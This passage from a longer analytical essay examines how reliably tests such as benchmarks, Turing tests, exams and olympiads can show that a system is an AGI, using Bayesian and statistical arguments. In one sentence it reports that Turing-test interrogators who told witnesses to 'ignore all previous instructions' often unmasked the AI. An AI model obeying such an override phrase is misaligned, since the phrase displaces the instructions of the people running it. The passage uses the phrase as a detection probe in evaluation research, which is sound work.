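Two people can therefore agree completely about how good a test is, see the same pass, and end up 16% and 95% sure that the system is an AGI. Someone who starts at 10% and wants to be 90% sure needs a likelihood ratio of at least 81. If an AGI passes 95% of the time, reaching that ratio requires that at most about 1.2% of other systems pass.

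How often an AGI passes matters much less than how often other systems pass. If the test were so hard that an AGI passed only 60% of the time, a pass with a 5% false-pass rate would still raise the probability that the system is an AGI from 10% to 57%.

Failing the lax test, which half of non-AGI systems pass, lowers the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to about 1%. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic, calling benchmark results "probably necessary but insufficient evidence" of AGI. But the 1% figure assumes that an AGI would almost always pass, and Turing, for example, didn't assume this. If an AGI passed the lax test only 60% of the time, a failure would lower the probability from 10% to just 8%.

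### How anyone could estimate it

The direct way to estimate a false-pass rate is to give the test to many systems that aren't AGI and count how many pass, as a laboratory checks a medical test on healthy volunteers. But the testers must first decide, without using the test, which systems aren't AGI, so the rate depends on their definition of AGI as well as on the test. GPT-5 falls well short of AGI on the psychometric definition, so under that definition any pass it gets on a graded test is false. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the first large language models were already general, would count the same pass as correct.

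Even with an agreed definition of AGI, there may be too few systems to measure how often non-AGI systems pass. If the false-pass rate were 5%, the chance that none of 60 such systems passed would be about 4.6%. Testers would therefore need about 60 non-AGI systems, all failing, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and about 300, all failing, to be equally confident that it is below 1%.

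Those systems would also have to be unrelated to each other, but developers train real ones on overlapping text by similar methods. A weakness in the test that lets one system pass will therefore probably let similar systems pass too. Counting settings of the same model separately further inflates the number of systems that appear to pass independently. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard with 548 entries, but each entry is one model at one level of effort, so the same model can appear more than once.

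Past systems are also a poor guide to future ones. Once something valuable depends on passing the threshold, developers have a reason to train for it, so the share of non-AGI systems that pass may rise. Testers could pay teams to try to build deliberately narrow systems that pass. If a team succeeded on a small budget, that would show the test is bad, but testers couldn't use repeated failures to estimate the share of non-AGI systems that pass.

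For now, people have to judge the false-pass rate indirectly, by looking at the ways in which a system without general ability could pass.

### When several passes count as one

Chen and colleagues rely on accumulated evidence, and this is sound under Bayes' rule if the tests are independent. Suppose that five tests each have a likelihood ratio of 2, because an AGI passes each one 90% of the time and other systems pass 45% of the time. Each pass is weak evidence alone, but the ratios of independent tests multiply, so passing all five gives $2^5 = 32$. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 32 to 9, which raises the probability that the system is an AGI from 10% to about 78%.

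Now suppose the five tests all measure the same thing, so any system that passes the first is certain to pass the rest. The last four passes add no evidence, and belief stays at about 18%, the level it reached after the first pass.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose a non-AGI system that has passed the first test passes each later one 80% of the time, because whatever fooled the first graders usually fools the next, while an AGI passes each one 90% of the time. Each later pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and all five passes together raise the probability that the system is an AGI from 10% to about 26%.

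Independence here means that once we know whether a system is AGI, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another. It doesn't require an AGI's successes to be unrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the extreme version as a naive assumption behind many leaderboards, in which each benchmark measures a separate ability and no two abilities correlate.

Zhu's data are far from that picture. The leaderboard reports scores on benchmarks of academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional work. Zhu took the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study and found that the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the systems identically. For four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the differences between systems. A summary with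 three underlying factors raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Another good score on a benchmark like these therefore adds some evidence, but usually not much. If none of the 96 is AGI, this kind of overlap makes a system that wrongly passes one test more likely to wrongly pass others.

### The tasks that nobody sampled

If an AI system has a true failure rate of $f$, its chance of completing 60 graded tasks without a failure is $(1-f)^{60}$, which drops to 5% when $f$ is about 4.9%. Graders who see 60 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails fewer than about one in twenty such tasks. With no failures in $n$ tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure.

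This limit applies only to tasks from the same source as the test. Suppose the organisers want to assess all of a lawyer's work but take every task from the written part, which is 90% of it. If the system fails every task in the other 10%, its overall failure rate could be as high as 14.5%, and adding more written tasks would not reveal the problem.

Majumdar relies on the same idea in his proof about changing the mixture of tasks. The size of the shift needed for a system to lose AGI status depends on how far its failure rate is below the limit, though he calls the shift arbitrarily small. If the definition allows 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time, about 4% of the weight has to move to tasks it fails. A system already at the limit would lose AGI status after any such shift.

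The choice of weights also matters. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without realising it is an AI. Mann would recognise "transformative AI" once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. If a fifth of jobs accounted for half of all pay, a system could meet this standard while failing the test for the other four-fifths.

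The tasks must also be new to the system. Majumdar borrows a result from learning theory for systems that have adapted to the very tasks on which they are scored. The expected difference between such a system's average on those $n$ tasks and its true average, with scores from 0 to 1, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information the adapted system carries about which tasks were in the sample. If $I$ is zero, there is no expected inflation. With 60 tasks, about 43 bits are enough to raise the limit to 1, at which point it guarantees nothing. At one bit per character, the estimate for English that Shieber's argument relied on, that is less than a line of text. The real inflation may be much smaller, but the score alone can no longer show that it is.

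### An average can hide a zero

A system can also pass despite failing one ability if the organisers average its marks. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%, which is above most cut-offs. Its geometric mean is zero, because that mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this contrast into a score. The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a family with one adjustable number, $p$:

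$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are the scores on the $n$ abilities. Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and $p=-1$ gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. If the tenth ability scores 10% instead of zero, the three means are 91%, 79% and 53%. Fourati's coherence measure averages $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1, so strengths only partly compensate for weaknesses.

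Fourati applied this measure to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for two OpenAI models. GPT-4's score fell from an ordinary average of 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's figures for GPT-5 average one point more than the 57% reported earlier.) GPT-5's score dropped mainly because it got zero for storing long-term memories. Raising that zero to 30% would lift the ordinary average by only three points, but it would raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

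GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth, which prevents a single zero from making the whole mean zero. With one trillionth instead, the mean would be about 4%.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but that score combines five skills, and GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, adaptation. Fourati calculates that the geometric mean of the five is 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. A blind person would also score zero on visual processing, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence.

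Fourati also points out that the coherence scores resemble results on hard reasoning tests, such as 18% for one version of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, but the objection to averaging holds without it. All these means are equal at 100%, the level at which Hendrycks and colleagues recognise AGI, so the objection doesn't affect their definition. It does affect a threshold set at an ordinary average of 90%, unless each ability also has a minimum mark.

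### Luck near the cut-off

Suppose that graders compare an AI system's work with a professional's 220 times, and the system passes if it wins at least half. If its true win rate, the share it would win over an unlimited number of comparisons, is 48%, it should fail. But the result of 220 comparisons typically varies by about 3.4 percentage points, so the system would pass about three times in ten. A system with a true win rate of 52% would fail about one time in four.

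Luck mostly helps systems whose true win rate is just below the threshold. A system with a true win rate of 30% would almost never pass this test. But if a developer submits five versions, each with a true rate of 48% and its own fresh set of comparisons, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%. Anyone who sees only the passing result can't tell whether it came from one attempt or several.

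With 2,200 comparisons, a system with a true win rate of 48% would pass about 3% of the time. Organisers who can't run that many could keep to 220 comparisons and require a win rate of about 57%, which puts 50% outside the usual margin of error.

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If five graders each judge the same 44 pairs, the 220 verdicts may not be independent, because an unusually good piece of work may win all five of its comparisons. If verdicts on the same pair are moderately correlated (a correlation of 0.5), the 220 verdicts carry about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the 48% system passes nearly four times in ten. Disagreement among graders about the same work adds further variation.

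Reports of AI results often leave all this out. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to Zhu, the review found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### Whether the mark measures the right thing

More comparisons reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if the marks lack construct validity, meaning that they consistently measure something other than general ability. A thermometer in direct sunlight may give the same reading every minute without showing the air temperature. Zhu reports that about 53% of the benchmarks in Bean's review came with some evidence of construct validity.

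Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies it to AI by separating a score from the capability it is meant to measure. People who want an AI system to do their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

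*Measuring what Matters* lists several kinds of validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible test of the property, and most peer-graded thresholds have this, since an expert's approval looks like a sign of competence. It has content validity if the tasks cover every important aspect of the property, which is much harder to claim for general intelligence. The remaining kinds require marks to correlate with other measures of the same property and not with measures of something else. If a system's marks for legal reasoning rose and fell with how polished its prose was, the graders might be marking the prose.

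A test that is valid for people may measure something else in a machine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a working-memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already searched. Language models keep no record between turns, so the researchers gave them the full history of moves.

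Eleven human volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1 without the history and 0.98 with it, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models did badly on the harder picture version even with the history. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information, so its difficulty was in using what the pictures showed. Two equal marks on this test could therefore reflect different abilities. Eleven volunteers are too few for a precise comparison, but what helped them clearly differed from what helped the models.

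### Why the same mark says more about a person

If a person and an AI system get the same mark for the same legal brief, we learn more about the person's other abilities than about the system's. One reason is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. He proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain the pattern.

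David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute summarises the later evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people on a set of tests, and versions of *g* from separately designed sets correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts performance at work. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is a real capacity or just a summary of many overlapping processes. Either way, a mark in one ability is evidence about other abilities that correlate with it. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, for example, people at the 98th percentile in one are on average at about the 84th in the other.

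We can also learn something from a person's mark because we already know a lot about people. A lawyer who writes a good brief can almost certainly remember next week what her client told her today, learn the habits of a new office, and notice that she has misunderstood a question. Nearly every adult can do these things, so they hardly affect anyone's test scores.

Before seeing the mark, the examiner is almost certain that a human candidate has general human abilities, and needs the mark only as evidence of whether she can also practise law. For an AI system, the same mark would have to be evidence of both general abilities and the ability to practise law.

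### The general factor in language models

Krakauer investigated whether language models have a general factor of their own, using published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The scores came from 14 benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. These benchmarks have answer keys or automatic checks, so no peers graded the work. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop reporting scores on old tests and early models were never tested on new ones.

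He treated the models as if they were people taking a set of mental tests. His method, principal component analysis, works in three steps:

1. Convert the scores on every benchmark to a common scale.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across models.
3. Find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This is the first component, which he calls G.

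Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare in pairs. All 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, a single general factor, G, accounted for 90% of the differences in scores, far more than *g*, the general factor in human intelligence, does in people.

Time explains part of this, since newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Krakauer removed the trend by calculating how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. G then accounted for 77%, which is still a strong general factor.

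The "fall" in his title is the drop in the share of differences on the five benchmarks that G accounted for, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers began to use different designs and to train for particular skills such as coding.

The general factor is well established, but its decline is still uncertain. Each figure rests on seven models, and he gives no margin of error for the difference. For later models the share was 64% on four benchmarks, but he had only four models and says that he can't test the result. In Zhu's larger set from July 2026, the first component still accounted for 79%, though that set uses other benchmarks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

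Krakauer also reports that after he subtracts G, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of the effect. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in G, so the remainders for each model must add up to nearly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark forces low ones elsewhere. This alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

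The strong general factor makes a mark useful for predicting a model's results on similar benchmarks, but it doesn't follow that a mark is better evidence about a model than about a person, because the factor has different causes in each. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in language models largely reflects size, because bigger models do better at everything, and nothing comparable is true of people. Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping text and work to improve their scores on known benchmarks. A developer who trains a model for all the popular tests at once will produce a general factor whether or not the model can do anything else.

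In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in models' test scores, compared with 40–50% in human samples. They declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test.

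An ability also can't correlate with others unless the models in a study differ in it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5 did much better in mathematics and reasoning. If every model in a study lacks an ability, G looks just as strong as it would if they all had it.

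## Conversations judged by human interrogators

The graders in a Turing test only need to be human, so researchers can recruit hundreds of them and measure how often a system passes.

The first large tests of language models used a simplified form, in which a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one such game, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and were right in only 60% of their games against bots. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, compared with 66% for real people. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge with nobody to compare may call most partners human. There is also no official pass mark. *Who are you?* points out that the five minutes and 70% people associate with Turing come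 from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, and he didn't make them a condition of passing.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to the form with two witnesses. An interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. A system passed if interrogators identified the person no more often than they would by guessing, which is half the time. The 73% in Chen and colleagues' first tier of evidence comes from this experiment.

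The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator sent each witness about four.

Every language model received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules of the game, recent news and some facts that the participants would know, such as which psychology courses were running. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts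 on seven models.

The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
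| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and Jones and Bergen included it to check the graders. If the interrogators had paid no attention and guessed, every system would have scored about 50%, which would look like a pass. The interrogators chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they could at least reject a crude imitation. Several who judged ELIZA to be human said it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

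A system passes this test when the data don't show that interrogators can tell it from a human, and a small study often fails to detect a real difference. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which isn't significantly below 50%. If it had won 42% of 760 games, it would clearly have failed. Jones and Bergen don't count this result as a robust pass, partly because the undergraduates did detect the model.

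GPT-4.5 with the persona raises the opposite problem, since interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked real people. Reversing every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the model wasn't strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and an AI system can be above average at this, just as it can be at writing code.

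### What the persona changed

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 36% of the time without the persona and 73% of the time with it, though the persona didn't improve its reasoning or add to its knowledge of the world beyond how to present itself. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human about as often as ELIZA, though only GPT-4o can write working computer programs.

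How interrogators questioned the witnesses explains much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's examples include chess, arithmetic and poetry. Their stated reasons for verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some reported only a gut feeling. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something tended to be right. A system with very broad knowledge therefore has to hide some of it to pass, so greater ability can lower its score.

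Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 passed, but they don't make passing a measure of general ability. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that it measures "humanlikeness", or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

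Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because a model has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a well-chosen style may be what makes a model more convincing than a person typing normally. Jones and Bergen remark that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Even with the right style, a model still has to follow the conversation and improvise in character, which is more than ELIZA can do.

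### More time and different judges

Five minutes may be too short to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, and conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56% when the models used the same persona as before, while ELIZA fell to 17%. LLaMa's drop from 65% among Prolific participants in the shorter games could be due to chance.

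Under the psychometric definition of AGI this is a false pass, since fifteen minutes of conversation can't expose GPT-5's lack of long-term memory.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because its training data contain much less Finnish than English. They also had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt from the game description that human players received, instead of writing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

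The model passed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong, and in three the judge was too uncertain for the verdict to count. Jones and Bergen had inferred from their basic prompt that even very capable models couldn't easily work out how to seem human on their own. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

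The Finnish test was also less thorough than its length suggests. Judges asked only about five questions each, because they were answering another judge's questions at the same time. With only 36 judges, the data are compatible with a true accuracy of about two in three, which would be a fail. The judges' methods are more informative. When they relied on language, especially slang and colloquial grammar, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

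Segersven and Henttonen nevertheless think that critics who call a pass mere mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires. In earlier games without AI, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. On this view, a machine that passes has achieved something real by showing credible membership of a particular social group, but it may fail with another group. When rock climbers were the judges, a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

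It is still unclear whether specialists in AI or psychology would do better. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect in their later experiments. They did find that interrogators who typed nonsense, or who told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right unusually often. They leave it to future work to recruit experts, pay people for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback.

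### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, for charity, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Both saw that the outcome would depend on the details of the test, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules much stricter than those of any experiment above.

Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of typed conversation in total. A committee chooses the judges. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people acting for them, hold two of its three seats, and together they fill the third. The computer has to meet two conditions:

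- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

Judges may call any number of candidates human, so without the ranking, a computer could pass just because two judges called every candidate human.

A two-hour conversation would probably eliminate a system that can manage only a few minutes of small talk, because a judge has time to teach the candidate a game, return to an earlier answer or work through a long problem. One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market, defends the test's difficulty by arguing that it demands much more than intelligence, so a pass would leave no room for doubt. But the difficulty helps only if it excludes systems that lack general ability, and much of it lies in impersonation. The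 rules explicitly allow candidates to invent their life stories, so a good persona would still help.

Three judges are also very few. If a computer had a 40% chance of fooling each judge independently, it would fool at least two of them about 35% of the time, although it would still have to meet the ranking condition. Supporters can pay for additional sessions before 2029, which gives a borderline system several chances. Each session includes at least three rounds of interviews, and the rules don't specify how many rounds the computer must pass.

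People announced a winner too early in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test. The Daily Dot noted that its judges had talked to it for only five minutes and that it needed to convince just 30% of them. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil didn't claim victory and expected a long period of dubious claims. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet either, since only a session held under the bet's rules counts.

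In late 2025, forecasters disagreed about the outcome. Those answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Traders in a market listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave it a 52% chance.

### The adversarial test in Metaculus's AGI question

Metaculus also asks when the first general AI system will appear, and its definition, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test. Participants can exchange text, images and audio. The test is adversarial, meaning that the organisers tell judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine. These instructions address the main weakness of Jones and Bergen's games, in which most interrogators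 just chatted.

The same system must also meet three conditions that don't depend on interrogators. It must assemble a detailed model car from instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware, score at least 90% on average (and 75% in every subject) on a large set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers, for example, so a patchwork of specialised programs doesn't qualify.

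A system that could only talk would fail this combination of tasks, however convincing its persona. But a system could pass them all and still be unable to learn a new occupation or remember last week's work. The exam questions and programming problems are also public, so developers can train on similar ones. The conversation and the car task each require only one successful demonstration, so luck could play some part in a pass.

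A larger gap is that developers can resolve the question with a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet the criteria, even if no judge has tested it.

The question was still open in mid-2026, when the median forecast from about 1,900 people on Metaculus was the early 2030s. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers only the conversation, and in October 2025 its forecasters expected an AI to pass in May 2029.

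Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, defines the arrival of AGI as the first system capable of passing an adversarial test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. To pass, the AI must be rated more human than at least a third of its human rivals by at least half the judges. Samotsvety concedes that judges might still identify an AGI as a machine long after it had become enormously capable and valuable. The definition could therefore date the arrival of AGI years too late.

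### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a test that doesn't involve impersonation. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he complains that programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He thinks developers should want systems that do useful work, and that a test should measure this.

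In the Turing-AGI Test, the subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, working on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

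Slang and a charming persona would help little in this test unless the job required charming customers. There is no published set of questions that developers could tune a system to. The training period also brings the test closer to Chollet's definition than any ordinary conversation does, because the judge can watch the subject learn. But the judge can't see how much of the job the system already knew. A participant in *The Batch*, a discussion on DeepLearning.AI's forum, doubts that people can design any task new enough to stop a system from relying on familiar patterns, and call-centre work certainly wouldn't be new enough.

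The larger difficulty is that Ng's test may cover too few tasks. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but as he describes the test, a system can pass by doing one job chosen by one judge. A system that succeeds as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper. Different judges could set dozens of jobs, but Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges a pass would require, or whether judges should know which subjects are human.

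Ng's main argument for the test is that most people would expect a real AGI to pass it, so a failure would be informative. He says he would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because it would deflate exaggerated claims. The argument doesn't show how often a system without general ability would pass. Ng is confident only that a company whose system passed would have built something "incredibly valuable", which could also be true of a system that does a narrow range of work very well. His letter of January 2026 reports no trial of the test.

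## Marks from examiners, olympiad coordinators and referees

Ng's test would need judges to invent new tasks. Universities, olympiads and scientific conferences already have tasks, pass marks and qualified graders, and all three have assessed AI work. These graders know their subject, which most interrogators in a Turing test don't, and they have no reason to reward a charming persona. But these institutions designed their marking for people, who have many other abilities that nobody needs to test.

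### A university degree as the threshold

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, told New Scientist in 2012 that he would consider AGI achieved once a robot could enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and graduate. His survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) also describes a version for an online university, in which the system has to choose its own courses and deal with professors and fellow students as a human would. On a physical campus, it would also have to find its way around and handle any objects the coursework required.

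A system without general ability would find earning a degree much harder than holding a conversation. A degree takes three or four years, and students have to use what they learned in the first year in their final year, so a system that couldn't form long-term memories would struggle. Dozens of examiners mark each student's work, and they are unlikely to share all the same blind spots. However, a history degree doesn't show that the graduate could learn bookkeeping, and plenty of people with general intelligence would never get a degree.

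The test also depends on the system taking the whole course. If someone else enrols, picks the modules and feeds the system one exam question at a time, the system skips most of what makes a degree demanding.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading had GPT-4 write exam answers for five modules of the university's psychology degree. They submitted 33 unedited scripts under the names of invented students. Real students took the same exams at home without supervision, and the markers didn't know about the experiment.

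The markers failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts. On average, these scripts scored half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work. The researchers calculated an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts in a module would outscore the same number of real scripts picked at random. Students did better than GPT-4 in one final-year module, possibly because the module demanded more abstract reasoning.

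GPT-4 dates from 2023, but these results are still useful because it clearly was not AGI in the psychometric sense. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a score of only 27%. Anyone who had treated a good mark in these exams as proof of AGI would have wrongly passed it repeatedly. None of the invented students had to remember anything from one exam to the next.

### The class that averaged 96

In spring 2026, a class at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm in economics. Their professor, Roberto Serrano, suspects that most of them cheated with AI. He had changed the format out of concern for his students' mental health after a mass shooting on campus, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports. The exam was closed-book, and 40 of the 86 students got full marks, according to a student newspaper article relayed in *Straws in the Wind* (UCLA Faculty Association,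 2026).

The average had usually been between 65 and 80, and Serrano says he had made this exam harder than earlier ones. He found many of the answers oddly convoluted, even when they were correct. When he and his graduate students gave ChatGPT the questions, they got similar answers.

Headlines compare the 96 with a 48, the class average on the final exam, which students sat in person, as The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* explains. Neither number is an AI system's mark, and the two come from different exams and partly different groups of students. Eighteen students dropped the course after Serrano announced that he would compare the two sets of marks, and nine others missed the final. SoylentNews (2026), reposting a report by Ars Technica, adds that 22 of those 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

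The case suggests that a chatbot could write excellent answers to a difficult undergraduate exam, but it doesn't show how good those answers were, because nobody knows which ones came from ChatGPT or how much students changed them. The fall to 48 suggests that the midterm marks were a poor measure of what many of these students could do without help. It isn't evidence against the chatbot's ability, since the chatbot didn't sit the final.

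Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney draws a much stronger conclusion, that AGI is already here. In *Evaluating Intelligence* (2026), he argues that machine intelligence has become as hard to test as human intelligence, and for the same reasons: tests saturate, developers and students prepare for them, and nobody can break the ability down into parts that tests could measure separately. He writes that "the difficulty is itself the evidence," and concludes that both kinds of test must be aimed at the same thing, general intelligence.

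This doesn't follow, because tests also fail in these ways when the ability behind the scores is narrow. Pocket calculators made arithmetic homework nearly useless for finding out what pupils could do, and nobody thinks calculators are generally intelligent. Pesce is right that examiners have lost a method they relied on, but a system can cause that just by being good at exam questions.

### Olympiad medals

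Olympiads avoid some of these problems because the questions are new and strict experts mark full proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. Mathematicians called coordinators apply a common marking scheme and agree each score with the leaders of the student's team.

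Two companies reported gold-medal scores for AI systems at the 2025 IMO, but only one had gone through the organisers' marking.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An unreleased experimental model |
| Reported score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Who marked the proofs | IMO coordinators, by the same criteria as for students | Three former IMO medallists working for OpenAI's evaluation |

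Both systems solved five problems and got no points for the sixth. Their total of 35 points was exactly the cut-off for gold, which about a tenth of the students reached. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes, and there is no particular reason to doubt the score. But a company that chooses its own graders can also decide whether and when to announce the result.

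IMO coordinators officially marked Google DeepMind's proofs, but Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisers could confirm only that proofs were correct. They couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether humans had been involved. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the coordinators couldn't check part of what they would have needed to know to judge a system by that definition.

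The result also applied only to those two systems, with the resources behind them. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had human judges mark publicly available models' answers to the same six problems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. The chatbots that the public could use in July 2025 were therefore much weaker on these problems than the systems that won gold.

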